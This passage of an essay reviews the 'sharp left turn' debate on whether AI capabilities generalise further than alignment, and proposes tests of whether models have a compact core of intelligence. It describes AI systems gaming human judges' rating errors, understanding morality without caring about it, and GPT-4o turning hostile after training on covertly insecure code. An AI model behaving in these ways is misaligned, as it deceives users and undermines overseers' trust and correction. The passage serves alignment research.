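Other writers reverse the fifth premise, arguing that alignment generalises further than capabilities. Steven Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) sets out the cases for and against this view. Beren Millidge defended it in 2024, partly on the grounds that it is easier to judge whether an outcome is good than to bring it about, as when a person can recognise a good bridge but not design one.

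Ebtekar and colleagues use the idea of an information vantage point to choose a reference machine, and the same idea could apply to human values. A full description of those values would be very long for a bare universal machine, but for a model that has already learned from a vast amount of human writing, a phrase such as "what a conscientious doctor would do" might point to much of what its makers want. The intended values could then have a short description relative to what the model knows, though not in absolute terms.

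A short pointer is not enough, though. Soares warns that a system can answer moral questions well without caring about the answers, just as a person who understands evolution does not start eating in order to have descendants. Yudkowsky adds that human judges make predictable mistakes. The best predictor of their ratings will therefore reproduce those mistakes, and a system that maximises the ratings will seek out cases where the judges are wrong.

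Byrnes traces part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people supervise the AI. People who check each step can correct a goal that is going wrong. A system that works on its own for a long time gets no such correction, and Byrnes is mostly pessimistic. The strength of the fifth premise may therefore depend on how people use an AI system as well as on how compact the system's goals are.

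### What recent systems could show

Many striking achievements of AI systems could come from either a compact core or a large collection of learned techniques. Genewein and colleagues list several from 2026, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow, the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one language to another in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel. A system without a compact core could do these things if it had absorbed enough techniques from mathematics and code, where examples are plentiful and a computer can often check the result. The use of one network design for text, images and sound is also compatible with both explanations, because networks that learn in the same way can still have different mechanisms after training.

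Other observations would count for one side or the other:

| Observation | Expected with a shared mechanism | Expected with accumulated content |
|---|---|---|
| A small model with a search engine competes with a large one on hard problems | The gap nearly closes | The gap stays large |
| Researchers switch off a small group of internal parts | Many unrelated skills get worse together | A few related skills get worse |
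| A model trains heavily on one field and then tries another, with all the necessary facts supplied | Reasoning improves in both fields | Reasoning improves mainly in the first |
| A model meets a field that is absent from its training data | It learns from a few examples | It needs extensive new training |

The comparison of small and large models tests Andrej Karpathy's 2025 suggestion that a model with about a billion weights could hold a "cognitive core" that thinks well and looks up the facts it lacks. The test is imperfect because some knowledge is hard to look up. For example, a mathematician who knows a thousand proof techniques recognises when to use one, and a search engine cannot easily supply that ability.

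Experiments that switch off a system's internal parts also need care, because many skills can depend on a part that nobody would call the core of intelligence. Disabling the parts that read English, for example, would break every skill that depends on reading English. Researchers would have to exclude parts that only handle input and output, and then check whether the remaining parts that many skills share do anything like weighing evidence or planning.

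Researchers looking inside language models have so far found a mixture of general mechanisms and narrower tricks. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produces its answers. When they asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model used many of the same internal parts for the meaning and different ones for the language of the answer. Its addition looked more like a set of tricks. For 36 + 59, one route estimated the rough size of the answer, and another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it must end in 5. The parts that handled the final digits behaved like a small table, but the model also used them outside explicit sums, for example to work out the year in a journal citation.

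This mechanism is shared but local. A model could contain thousands of such reusable parts without having a single core, and the accumulated-content account needs only a small revision to include them. If whole problem-solving strategies were shared, that would be much stronger evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view.

Genewein and colleagues say that current models still have trouble with continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning. AIXI's definition consists almost entirely of continual learning and planning, so a system that had found a compact version of it should be good at both. These weaknesses are evidence against the claim that today's models already have the core. They are weaker evidence against future models acquiring it, since Soares does not claim that the sharp left turn has already happened.

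Evidence on the fifth premise comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to code. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class. So something like a character can spread from one domain to many, as capabilities are supposed to do. This weakens the claim that only capabilities generalise, but it is not reassuring, because the trait that spread was a bad one that nobody had intended.

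Soares does not count a model's good answers to moral questions as evidence for or against his view. He wrote that a technical understanding of intelligence could undermine it, and that seeing AI systems pass certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn might too, though he could not specify those levels beforehand. He acknowledged that people who doubt him now may therefore keep doubting until it is too late, and called this inconvenient.
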